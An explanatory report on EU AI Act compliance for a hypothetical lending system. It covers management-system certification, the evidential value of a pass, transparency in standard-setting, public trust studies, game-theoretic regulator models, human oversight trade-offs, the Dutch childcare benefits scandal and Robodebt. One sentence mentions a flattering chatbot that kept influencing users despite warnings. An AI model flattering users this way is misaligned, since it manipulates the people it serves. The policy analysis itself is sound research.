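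An auditor can certify a provider's management system without testing its product. For the loan system, the auditor might confirm that the provider measures accuracy for each group, that a named manager reviews the results and that staff followed the procedure last year. The provider could pass all these checks even if the system were wrong for 30 percent of self-employed applicants, as long as the manager saw the figure and approved the release. The provider also defines the scope of its management system, so the bank should check that the certificate covers the team that built the loan system.

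Complying with ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. An annex to the draft of EN 18286 maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has presumably done some of the work for EN 18286 already. But EN 18286 explicitly covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the JRC found that international standards tend to protect the organisation's own objectives. EN 18286 still has the same basic limitation as ISO/IEC 42001 because both are management standards.

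The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is looser. It is voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies that use it. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the loan system, mapping would include working out who applies for loans, measuring would produce the 30 percent figure, and managing would mean deciding what to do about it. Governing covers who is responsible for this work. NIST deliberately let organisations decide how much risk to accept.

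When a provider tells the bank that it follows the NIST framework, the provider is describing its own practices, and nobody outside the company may have checked them. The bank would learn more by asking for the measurements.

### What a pass is worth

How much a certificate should raise the bank's confidence depends on how often bad systems get one. Let s be the share of systems on the market that are sound, meaning that they meet the promise the bank cares about. Let p be the share of sound systems that pass the assessment, and q the share of unsound systems that pass. Then:

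confidence after a pass = s·p ÷ (s·p + (1 − s)·q)

Suppose there are 1,000 systems, of which 60 percent are sound, and 95 percent of the sound ones pass. The result for three values of q is:

| Unsound systems that pass | Sound systems with a pass | Unsound systems with a pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 570 | 40 | 93% |
| 50% | 570 | 200 | 74% |
| 90% | 570 | 360 | 61% |

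Before seeing a certificate, the bank should be 60 percent confident that the system is sound. If half the unsound systems pass, a certificate raises this to 74 percent. If 90 percent of them pass, the certificate raises it to only 61 percent, and a bank that paid extra for a certified product would have learned almost nothing from the certificate. To be 95 percent confident, the bank would need an assessment that no more than about 7.5 percent of unsound systems could pass.

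These figures are illustrative. The real value of q would be hard to find because someone would have to determine independently which certified systems were unsound.

The value of q also depends on which of the provider's promises the bank wants to check. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would probably notice if the provider had no procedure for handling complaints, so the certificate could belong in the first row for a promise to have one. If the promise is that the model is accurate for self-employed applicants, the same certificate could belong in the last row, because an auditor who never ran the model would have little chance of noticing that it was inaccurate for them.

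The evidence may be weaker still if providers can choose their assessor. Suppose half of unsound systems pass any one assessment, but a provider may try up to three assessors and show the bank only a pass. If the assessors' mistakes are independent, 87.5 percent of unsound systems will eventually get a certificate, and the bank's confidence that a certified system is sound should be 63 percent instead of 74. A public record of failed assessments would help. Self-assessment raises a similar concern because a company has an interest in passing its own product, although the risk of a fine gives it some reason to be honest.

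A second check can add a good deal of confidence if it differs from the first. If the certified system also passes a test on the bank's own old files, confidence rises from 74 to 84 percent. This assumes that the test, like the first check, passes 95 percent of sound systems and half of unsound ones, and that the two checks make their mistakes independently. A second auditor who read the same documents would add much less. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require providers to supply an environment where outsiders can rerun the providers' tests, and to list the functions they have not yet tested. Both requirements would make it harder for an unsound system to pass.

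Preparing for an audit may lead providers to fix their systems, and this is a better argument for weak certificates than the information they carry. If it raised the share of sound systems from 60 to 75 percent, the bank could be 76 percent confident that a certified system was sound, even if 90 percent of unsound ones still passed. Nearly all of the gain would come from the better systems. Whether audits improve AI systems this much is an empirical question that can't be settled by counting certificates.

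### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts involved, make consultants reveal their clients, and release minutes and working papers. It also asked for a better balance of interests.

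Companies have good reasons to take part in standard-setting, since their engineers know how the systems work. They can also afford to pay people to attend meetings for years, which most consumer groups and small firms cannot. The Commission proposed a reform of standard-setting in October 2026. It would require national standards bodies to reduce the cost of participation for small and medium-sized companies, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, welcomed the reform's aims but called for stronger representation of smaller companies.

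The Commission told the campaigners in January 2025 that several experts in fundamental rights were actively involved, many more than for other product safety laws. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. CEN and CENELEC describe participation in JTC 21 as the widest ever in European AI standardisation, a fairly modest claim because JTC 21 is the main European committee on the subject.

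Outsiders cannot easily check either side's account. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group, the Commission replied that it did not hold documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. Even a full list of members would settle only part of the argument, because a consumer advocate who attends twice a year and an engineer who drafts whole chapters would each count as one person.

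This matters more because the committee's choices are not purely technical. The bias draft's reference to a company's own specification, for example, could affect how hard a lender has to look for discrimination.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, and publicised the suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

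The suggestions are not binding, and the Commission may have limited power to act on them. In an April letter, the Ombudsman had asked whether the Commission had any legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have replied directly to the suggestions, but they had already defended their procedures. Responding to the EU's single market strategy, CEN and CENELEC (2025) called openness, transparency, consensus and inclusive participation the core principles of their system. When they announced the measures to speed up AI standards, they said the enquiry stage is open to all national members and stakeholders. They also pointed to a task group on inclusiveness that runs workshops and surveys and publishes a newsletter.

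An issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes all ongoing projects as confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. Some confidentiality is defensible, because experts may find it easier to compromise if nobody can quote them to their employers. That is a stronger reason to keep discussions private than to withhold the employers' names. An enquiry lets people see what the committee wrote, but not who asked for a clause or what it replaced.

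### Who can read them

Standards bodies often charge for the finished text of a standard, and an online catalogue offers EN 18286 for sale. Charging is awkward when a standard has legal effects. The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment.

The Court went further on 5 March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org*. Two non-profit groups had brought the case after the Commission refused them access to standards, mainly on toy safety. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. But as the Ombudsman's April letter notes, the judgment concerned finished and approved standards. It left open whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

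The Commission accepts the principle of free access. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, reports that Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, cited the Court at a March 2026 hearing in support of public, free and accessible standards. The October proposal would put harmonised standards online for free. This would cover about 3,650 of Europe's 27,000 standards, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*. The Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal. Standards bodies rely partly on sales, so someone will have to replace the lost income.

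Few loan applicants would read a standard, but a consumer group or a journalist might read one on their behalf. EN 18286 is currently the only standard they could hold a provider to. It would help them ask whether the provider had a procedure for testing its system, but probably not how many self-employed people the test should have included.

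## Whether the requirements change public trust

In arguing for AI regulation, the European Commission assumed that rules would build public trust. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, and their results depend a good deal on what they measured.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Studies of the public measure trust and reliance, which can differ, and also whether people accept a use of AI and consider it fair. A loan applicant might distrust lending software but still accept that banks use it for small loans and think it treated her fairly when she got one. A safeguard could change one of these outcomes without changing the others. For example, the stronger warning banners on the flattering chatbot lowered people's trust in it but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

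*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes and noted that researchers often use terms such as attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers focused on trust. Nearly 60 percent used surveys, and another 12.4 percent used experiments embedded in surveys. These methods can measure stated trust, acceptance and perceived fairness, but researchers using them rarely observe whether people rely on AI.

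### What people expect of government AI

The broadest recent figures are in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked people in its member countries how confident they were that government agencies using AI would meet six expectations. These averages give each country equal weight:

| Expectation | Confident |
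|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People had the least confidence in the qualities that safeguards are supposed to secure. About 35 percent were not confident about any of the six, and 22 percent were confident about five or six. Neutral and "don't know" answers together made up as much as a quarter of the total.

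Among people's views of government, the OECD found that the strongest predictor of optimism was believing that it would regulate new technologies appropriately. People who believed this were confident in 0.75 more of the six expectations, on average, than otherwise similar people. The OECD suggests there may be a virtuous cycle in which better governance leads to more trust. But people who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were also confident in 0.39 more expectations, and emissions policy has no obvious bearing on whether an AI system is fair. Some people probably think well of their government and answer all such questions generously.

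The differences between countries don't suggest that a strict law is enough to build trust. The AI Act became law between the OECD's 2023 and 2025 surveys, although most of its duties did not yet apply. The average share of people expecting appropriate regulation stayed about the same, at 42 percent in 2025. The five countries the OECD names as having considerably lower confidence (Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, the Slovak Republic and Slovenia) are all in the EU, while Finland is the only EU member among the five it names as having a confident majority. These countries differ in many other ways, so this is not evidence that the Act reduced confidence, and many respondents had presumably never heard of it.

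The surveys in *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) also found that trust in government consistently predicted acceptance of administrative AI in the United Kingdom and Japan, whereas trust in other people mattered less. Support fell when AI took on complex or discretionary decisions, where overseers and explanations would presumably be most useful.

### Wanting a safeguard and trusting because of it

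Pollsters often ask which safeguards people want. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a safeguard, so a large majority for human oversight or transparency is not very informative. It also doesn't show whether people would trust AI more if the safeguards were adopted. People may want safeguards because they distrust AI, and they may still distrust it once the safeguards are in place.

Demand for regulation can be a sign of distrust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. Support for slowing or banning advanced AI was higher among people who trusted the government more, and lower among people who trusted AI companies and their technology. A rule that satisfied the first group might therefore raise their trust in the regulator without changing their opinion of the companies.

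To find out whether a safeguard raises trust, researchers have to vary the safeguard and measure how trust changes. Most have done this by describing imaginary systems.

### Choosing between permit systems

In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. They recruited 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Each participant saw five pairs of AI-assisted systems for deciding on work visas, then five pairs for residents' parking permits. For half of the participants, location determined who got a parking permit, so officials had little discretion. For the others, permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, so officials had a lot of discretion.

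The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change affected the chance that people would choose a system, averaged over the system's other features.

| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is 90% instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Accuracy is 99% instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about the algorithm is available | −3 | −5 | −3 |
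| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy had the largest effect of these features, followed closely by cost. People valued the right to appeal at least as much as an increase in accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. Transparency and human involvement mattered much less. The evidence that human involvement had an effect is convincing only for visas. In the other cases, the 3-point effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 1-point effect could easily be chance. Human involvement also did little to make up for a system's other faults, such as low accuracy.

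Participants also rated each system's fairness. Accuracy and appeals raised these ratings, while more human involvement had at most a very small effect. A legislator who wanted the public to accept AI in government might conclude that appeals deserve more attention than having an official take part in every decision.

Participants had to choose one of two systems, so somebody who would have trusted neither still counted as preferring one. The figures therefore show which features make a system more acceptable than its rival, but not whether people trust it. Participants were also told each system's accuracy, whereas a real applicant would have to believe whoever measured it. Data quality itself was not one of the features, and the public may care a lot about what good data produce but not about how a provider checks them.

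"75 percent of the decision" is also an odd description of oversight, because a loan officer does not make three quarters of a decision. She may read the file carefully or just click "accept", and the participants could not tell which kind of official they were choosing.

*What Do People Want From Algorithms?* describes another conjoint experiment on government algorithms. Explanations, notice, a hearing and human involvement all made an algorithm more acceptable. Accuracy mattered most when people judged efficiency, but the policy area mattered most when they judged acceptability and fairness. The two experiments used different scenarios, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they show how easily a ranking of safeguards can change with the question.

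Gibbons (2025) registered a British experiment, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, to estimate how much accuracy people would give up for safeguards. Gibbons planned to ask 2,211 people to choose between systems that differ in transparency, the social worker's role, and how many children they wrongly miss or wrongly flag. The registration lists no results, but the design is better suited to studying oversight than a simple opinion poll because people must consider that a safeguard might make a system less accurate.

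### When the safeguard is an appeal

When people had to choose between systems, they favored those that allowed appeals, but appeals had less effect when researchers asked about trust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on AI in welfare decisions, in which researchers told some participants that people could hypothetically appeal the AI's decisions to human administrators. This raised trust slightly but did little to change participants' basic view of using AI.

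The two results are compatible. People can find a system that allows appeals clearly better than one that doesn't and still prefer to face neither. They may also doubt that an appeal would work, and a sentence in a questionnaire gives them little reason to believe it would.

The welfare research raises another problem with relying on opinion polls. The researchers asked people who did and did not receive benefits to estimate each other's views of AI. The misjudgments persisted even though the researchers offered British participants a bonus for close estimates. A survey of the general public could therefore show that a system is widely accepted even if the people it assesses distrust it. A bank, for example, would need to survey refused applicants to learn what they think of its software.

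### Experience and information

An experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gives some reason to doubt that safeguards will build trust in AI simply by making systems treat people well. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that they followed more than 1,500 workers, some of whom had an algorithm as their boss.

The workers were Americans on an online job platform. After a first survey in February 2023, either an algorithm or a member of the hiring team told each worker whether they had got the better-paid of two tasks. Whatever the answer, everyone then did the same work, rating eight short comments by experts. Some workers read mostly positive comments about AI, some mostly negative ones, and others comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, an apparently different employer asked for their views on using algorithms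 in public policy, for example to decide on parole or food stamps.

Having an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on these views, whether it gave the worker the better job or the worse one. But workers who had dealt with the algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort, so they had noticed it. Margalit and Raviv suggest that people may not connect their own dealings with AI to questions of public policy. Missing a two-dollar bonus is also a minor setback, and a more serious one, such as being refused a mortgage, might well change someone's mind.

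The comments had more effect. Workers who read positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Negative comments reduced support by 8 points. Initially sceptical people also became more favourable after reading positive comments. But views on using AI in decisions about punishing individuals, such as parole, hardly changed.

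This is encouraging for anyone who thinks the public can learn about AI, but seven of the eight comments leaned the same way, and no AI system changed in quality while people were reading them. A company's marketing department could use the same method as successfully as a regulator. In early 2023 only 15 percent of these workers were familiar with ChatGPT, so opinions may also have been easier to change then than now.

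### Labels and the missing test

A certification label gives people information in a very short form. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), one of the earliest studies of these labels. The scenarios ranged from music recommendations to medical diagnosis, hiring and loans. People reported more trust in AI and more willingness to use it when it had a label. But the same people answered before and after learning of the label, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Fischer and colleagues still regarded the effectiveness of AI trust seals as an open question in 2025.

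Even a large and reliable effect on trust would leave open the more important question of whether trust depends on the quality of the safeguards. Jacovi and colleagues proposed changing a system's real quality and checking whether trust follows. Researchers could test safeguards the same way, by showing some people a label backed by a thorough test and others the same label backed by a superficial one, and giving both groups a realistic chance to find out which they had. If trust rose equally in both groups, the label would be raising trust regardless of the quality of the test behind it. None of the experiments on permits, algorithmic bosses or labels included this comparison. They measured responses to descriptions, so they cannot show whether the public would notice if oversight became a formality.

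### What happens when nobody checks the regulator

The public's ability to notice could affect how regulators behave, as well as public opinion. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Trust AI Regulation?* using evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy others who are doing better. Their model has three populations. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, which here means using it. Providers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement.

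Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of providers that build safely and z the share of regulators that enforce. A provider pays an extra cost c for safety and loses u if a regulator punishes it for an unsafe product that people use. Then:

provider's gain from building safely = u·x·z − c

Safety pays only if enough users adopt AI and enough regulators enforce the rules. A regulator receives funding b when people use AI, pays k to enforce the rules, and pays a further v to punish an unsafe provider. If users trust without looking at what the regulator does, it gets b either way, so the funding cancels out:

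regulator's gain from enforcing = −k − v·x·(1 − y)

Regulators who cut corners always do better than those who don't, so others copy them, and providers then have no reason to pay for safety. If an unsafe system is still better than none, users go on trusting it and never get the safe version. They stop using AI altogether if it does them more harm than good. Raising the fine for providers doesn't help, because regulators don't impose it.

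Alalawi and colleagues modelled a system that rewards regulators for catching unsafe providers. This can work for a while, but if every provider becomes safe, regulators have nobody to catch and earn no rewards. They then stop enforcing the rules, and unsafe products return. In some versions of the model, this cycle never ends.

They then let users make their trust conditional, so that people use AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. Now a regulator that cuts corners loses its funding. With no special reward for catching anyone:

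regulator's gain from enforcing = b·x − k − v·x·(1 − y)

In one set of simulations, the regulator's benefit b is 4 and the enforcement cost k is 0.5. If everyone trusts conditionally and every provider is safe, enforcing is worth 4 − 0.5, or 3.5, to the regulator. If everyone trusts unconditionally, it is worth −0.5, because users won't walk away when the regulator fails to enforce. With an enforcement cost of 5, however, the gain is −1 even with conditional trust, and regulation collapses again. Careful users may then also miss out on products worth using even without proper regulation.

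The result depends heavily on the assumption about funding. A national financial supervisor does not usually lose its budget when people avoid lending software. The model fits private assessors a little better, if banks refuse to buy systems that a lax assessor has approved and providers therefore look for a strict one. It also assumes that everyone knows how good each regulator is, which the public finds hard to judge. Finally, it assumes that users who distrust the regulator can leave, but a loan applicant may have no alternative.

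*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) redefines trust as checking less often, in a model where users deal with the same provider many times. A bank might compare every recommendation with its own assessment at first, then check only occasional samples after a long run of good results, and return to full checks if it found a problem. This behavior is close to calibrated trust, and researchers could observe it.

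An example with made-up numbers shows why checks matter. Suppose a provider earns 4 each round that a bank uses its product, safety costs 1, and the fine for an unsafe product is 0.5. If the bank never checks, the provider earns 3 a round by being safe and 3.5 by being unsafe. If the bank checks and leaves after the first of ten rounds, an unsafe provider averages only 0.35 a round. But when all providers are safe, banks gain nothing from the expense of checking. They then have a reason to stop, which would make being unsafe more profitable again. A fine larger than 1 would make being unsafe less profitable than being safe, even without checks.

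In Bashir and colleagues' model, safe and widely used AI emerges when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do it at least occasionally. They see this as support for transparency, since good documentation makes checking easier. Neither model contains data about real users or regulators. The models are most useful as a warning that a campaign to make people trust AI could weaken the pressure that keeps it safe.

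### Trust as a policy goal

The legal scholars Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) think the EU has made a similar mistake in its basic approach. Their paper, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, examined the Commission's 2021 proposal, mainly as it would affect public institutions. The proposal aimed for trustworthy AI but, in their reading, treated a system as trustworthy if its remaining risks were acceptable. Experts, and often the provider's own staff, would decide what was acceptable before the product went on sale.

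Their objection is partly about who decides how many errors are acceptable, since the people a system wrongly refuses may disagree with its engineers. Groups that have suffered discrimination may also have good reason to distrust an official sign that a system is safe. The proposal defined no role for affected persons. The final Act gives them notice and, in some cases, an explanation, but it doesn't require providers to ask them which risks they would accept.

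Laux and colleagues also question whether the approach would produce trust. Studies of other technologies show that trust in institutions and acceptance of risk tend to go together, but it is unclear which causes which. If people accept risks because they trust the institutions managing them, they need to trust the AI Act before it can create trust. If they trust institutions because the risks seem acceptable, their trust will depend on how AI turns out and how they see it, and a conformity assessment may not affect either. In both cases, an institution has to keep demonstrating that it is trustworthy, so a single check before sale is not enough.

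The criticism applies most strongly to the policy's language. A law that limits risk can be worth having even if it doesn't increase trust in AI, and the Act also requires providers to monitor their products after release. But if officials judge such a law by whether trust and adoption rise, they may count increases caused by advertising as progress.

### Building distrust into the system

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes a different route to trust. Democracies hold elections and let courts review government decisions because they do not assume that officials will behave well. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka called it a paradox that this built-in distrust can lead people to trust the system. Laux applies the idea to human overseers of AI, who may be incompetent or have bad incentives.

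He sets out six principles, mainly for public institutions. A bank could adapt them roughly as follows:

- **Justification:** Officers give reasons for following or overriding a recommendation.
- **Periodical mandates:** An officer's authority to oversee the system expires unless a review renews it.
- **Collective decisions:** More than one person decides the difficult cases.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** The team that runs the system cannot also investigate complaints about it.
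- **Justiciability and accountability:** Applicants can challenge decisions, and someone has to answer for mistakes.
- **Transparency:** Outsiders can see how oversight works and what it finds.

Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved. He points out that if the oversight does not work, this trust is misplaced and may harm them. His principles are meant to improve the oversight first and let trust follow. This would give people something like the conditional trust in the game models, without each of them having to watch the regulator.

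*Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* makes the related point that a person can trust and distrust the same institution in different respects. An applicant might trust a bank to keep her money safe and still want someone to watch how it uses software. Laux's proposal concerns institutional design, though, and he does not test it on the public. People who see a bank checking its own officers might feel reassured, or they might suspect that the officers have done something wrong.

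### Relying on systems nobody can inspect

The case for visible safeguards starts from the fact that almost nobody can assess an AI system for themselves. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the Act as dividing this work. Providers and assessors produce the evidence, authorities supervise them, and the CE marking gives everyone else a short signal to act on. People already rely on lifts and medicines in much the same way. On this view, asking every applicant to form her own well-founded opinion of a credit model would be unrealistic and unfair, and a simple mark is useful because it spares her the effort.

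This is a good answer to the complaint that the public does not understand the evidence. It is a less convincing answer to Laux and colleagues, because the signal is only as reliable as the assessment behind it, and the provider of a lending system may carry out that assessment itself. The signal also has to reach the person who is supposed to rely on it. The marking comes with the software, so the bank's purchasing staff will see it, but the loan applicant probably won't.

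## How the requirements strengthen or undermine one another

The single CE marking on the loan system stands for duties that different people carry out. One team at the provider prepares the data and another writes the instructions for use, while the bank trains the officers and keeps the logs. Each group can do its job properly and still leave the next group without something it needs.

### From data gaps to overrides and back

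The provider has only 1,200 loan records for applicants who have recently arrived in the country, so it knows that its error estimate for this group is rough. If it states this in the instructions for use, the bank can show the officer a warning whenever a recent arrival applies, and the officer can check those files more carefully. When she overrides a refusal, she picks a reason from a short list, such as "foreign income missing".

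The system logs the reason, and an analyst at the bank notices that the same reason has come up 30 times in three months. The provider then checks its records, finds that it had been entering foreign income as zero, corrects the entries and retrains the model. The provider also has to test the new version and update the figures in the instructions, or the officer will watch for a problem that no longer exists.

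Anyone in this chain can break it by not passing on information. If the officer's screen has no field for reasons, the provider learns that she disagreed but not where to look. If the bank never sends its totals to the provider, the officer will keep correcting the same mistake by hand.

### Better data can make full review harmful

Suppose better data cut the system's error rate from 8 to 4 percent, leaving 400 errors in 10,000 applications. The officer still catches 40 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 2 percent of correct recommendations. Before the improvement, her reviews reduced the number of errors from 800 to 664. Now they raise it from 400 to 432, because she corrects 160 errors but adds 192 by overriding some of the 9,600 correct recommendations. By the break-even formula, her reviews would reduce errors only if she wrongly overrode fewer than about 1.7 percent of correct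 recommendations.

The bank could instead ask her to review only the cases the system is unsure about. Suppose the system flags 1,000 applications, which contain 250 of the 400 errors. She corrects 100 of those errors but wrongly overrides 2 percent of the 750 correct decisions, which adds 15 errors. The other 150 of the original 400 errors are in applications she never sees.

| Applications reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors remaining |
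|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| All 10,000 | 160 | 192 | 432 |
| 1,000 flagged, with 250 errors | 100 | 15 | 315 |
| 1,000 chosen at random, with 40 errors | 16 | 19 | 403 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on how reliable the flags are. If the flags are no better than chance, as in the last row, reviewing the flagged cases does slightly more harm than good. But the flags don't have to be very good to be useful, since reviews reduce errors as long as at least 48 of the 1,000 flagged recommendations are wrong.

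Unflagged errors are a bigger worry. A model trained on data from few recent arrivals may be wrong about them with high confidence, in which case a flag based on that confidence would miss the people who most need a second look. The provider can avoid this by flagging every recent arrival regardless of the model's confidence, but only if the provider knows about the gap in its data. A good data quality record can therefore improve oversight even when the provider cannot fill the gap.

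Reviewing 1,000 files a year also means about four a day instead of 40. If the officer needs two minutes to record her reasons for each decision, selective review cuts her logging time from 80 minutes a day to eight. The main obstacle is again Article 22 of the GDPR, because the bank would decide 9,000 applications without human review.

Selective review also makes the officer's overrides more useful to the provider, which might treat each one as a corrected label and train the next model on it. Under full review, 192 of the 352 overrides would be wrong, so the model would learn more mistakes than corrections. With good flags, only 15 of 115 would be wrong. Even then, the provider would do better to investigate the overrides than to assume they are correct.

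### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch benefits service, then part of the tax office, used machine learning to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators to give each new application a risk score between 0 and 1.

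One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, which the authority found unlawful and discriminatory. Another was how long ago the applicant had received a citizen service number, which newcomers get when they register. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government study published in April 2022, found that 21 percent of the childcare applicants selected for checks were not Dutch, compared with 4 percent of all recipients. The median selected applicant had held a number for two years, compared with 28 years for all recipients. The service dropped the citizenship indicator in October 2018, but the age of the number could still serve as a partial proxy for citizenship.

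Staff made every decision about benefits themselves, but when the model flagged a family's application as suspicious, they could not see why and so had no reason they could test.

The benefits service later examined these reviews in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), which found that staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of the nearly 93,000 applications the model had selected. This rate is weak evidence that the model was accurate, because the rules were so strict that a small mistake could count as an incorrect application. The Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), says that parents who had failed to pay part of their own contribution could have to repay the whole allowance. The service also had a financial reason to find errors, since it received €25 million for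 extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments.

The service's study compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 from other kinds of checks, and found no sign that staff had treated the model's selections more harshly. The comparison was poor for rent benefits, because many of the other files had just been through an earlier check. Even if the finding is right, it resolves only part of the concern about the model, which still influenced who went through a harsh process. About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people it selected are also recognised victims of the scandal.

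Much of the harm had little to do with machine learning. When officials suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used it before investigating them individually, and better training data would not have protected those families.

The evidence on what parents were told is mixed. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer. Yet the service's study found that 441 of 448 letters in its sample of childcare files clearly listed the information staff needed. Both could be true, since a letter can list documents without explaining what officials think is wrong. Staff did worse at following up. In 221 of those cases the parent did not reply fully, and staff sent a reminder in only 71, although the law required one before they stopped a benefit.

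Outsiders noticed the problem before the tax office admitted it. NL Times reports that complaints from a daycare centre in Almere and a childminder agency in Eindhoven led to the data protection authority's investigation. In July 2017 the tax office told the authority that it did not use nationality to select people for checks, a statement the director of benefits corrected in April 2019. The National Ombudsman had meanwhile criticised the treatment of 232 families, but the state secretary responsible at first considered it an isolated case. The courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

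Poor records made the investigation harder. Nobody had documented how the service trained the model before March 2016, so the privacy regulator could not check for itself whether earlier versions had used citizenship. It also lost some evidence because an employee had deleted the results of separate database searches by nationality. He gave the GDPR, a privacy law, as his reason, though he may have misunderstood it.

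The government's 2022 analysis concluded that the people who build such a model need to talk regularly with the staff who handle the cases it selects. It also recommended random samples or control groups. With a random sample, the service could have compared its 60 to 70 percent with the share of ordinary applications that staff would have corrected under the same strict rules.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt, a simple automated scheme with no machine learning, to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, described the automation as "a system of business rules" that could only take predefined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

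The data problem was the assumption that people earn their income evenly over the year. The summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which did not produce accurate results. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stop working and claim benefits for the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is A$500 a fortnight, so the software would treat her as having earned A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she correctly reported earning nothing.

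Even if her annual income figure was accurate and complete, it was a mistake to assume that she had earned it evenly over the year. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine assumptions of this kind. An expert who had reported to the commission wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students.

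A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The Dutch case suggests that having a human in the loop is not enough. An official who had to apply income averaging would have approved the same false debts. To avoid them, she would have needed the student's payslips and the authority to use them instead of the average.

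People inside the government lacked information, as did people outside it. Officials had warned that income averaging might require a change in the law, but the proposal that eventually went to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use it, and the commission found the proposal misleading, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. For future systems, the commission recommended telling the public in plain language how automated decisions work and letting independent experts examine the rules. If the student had known that the software spread her income over the whole year, she could have spotted the error without any technical knowledge.

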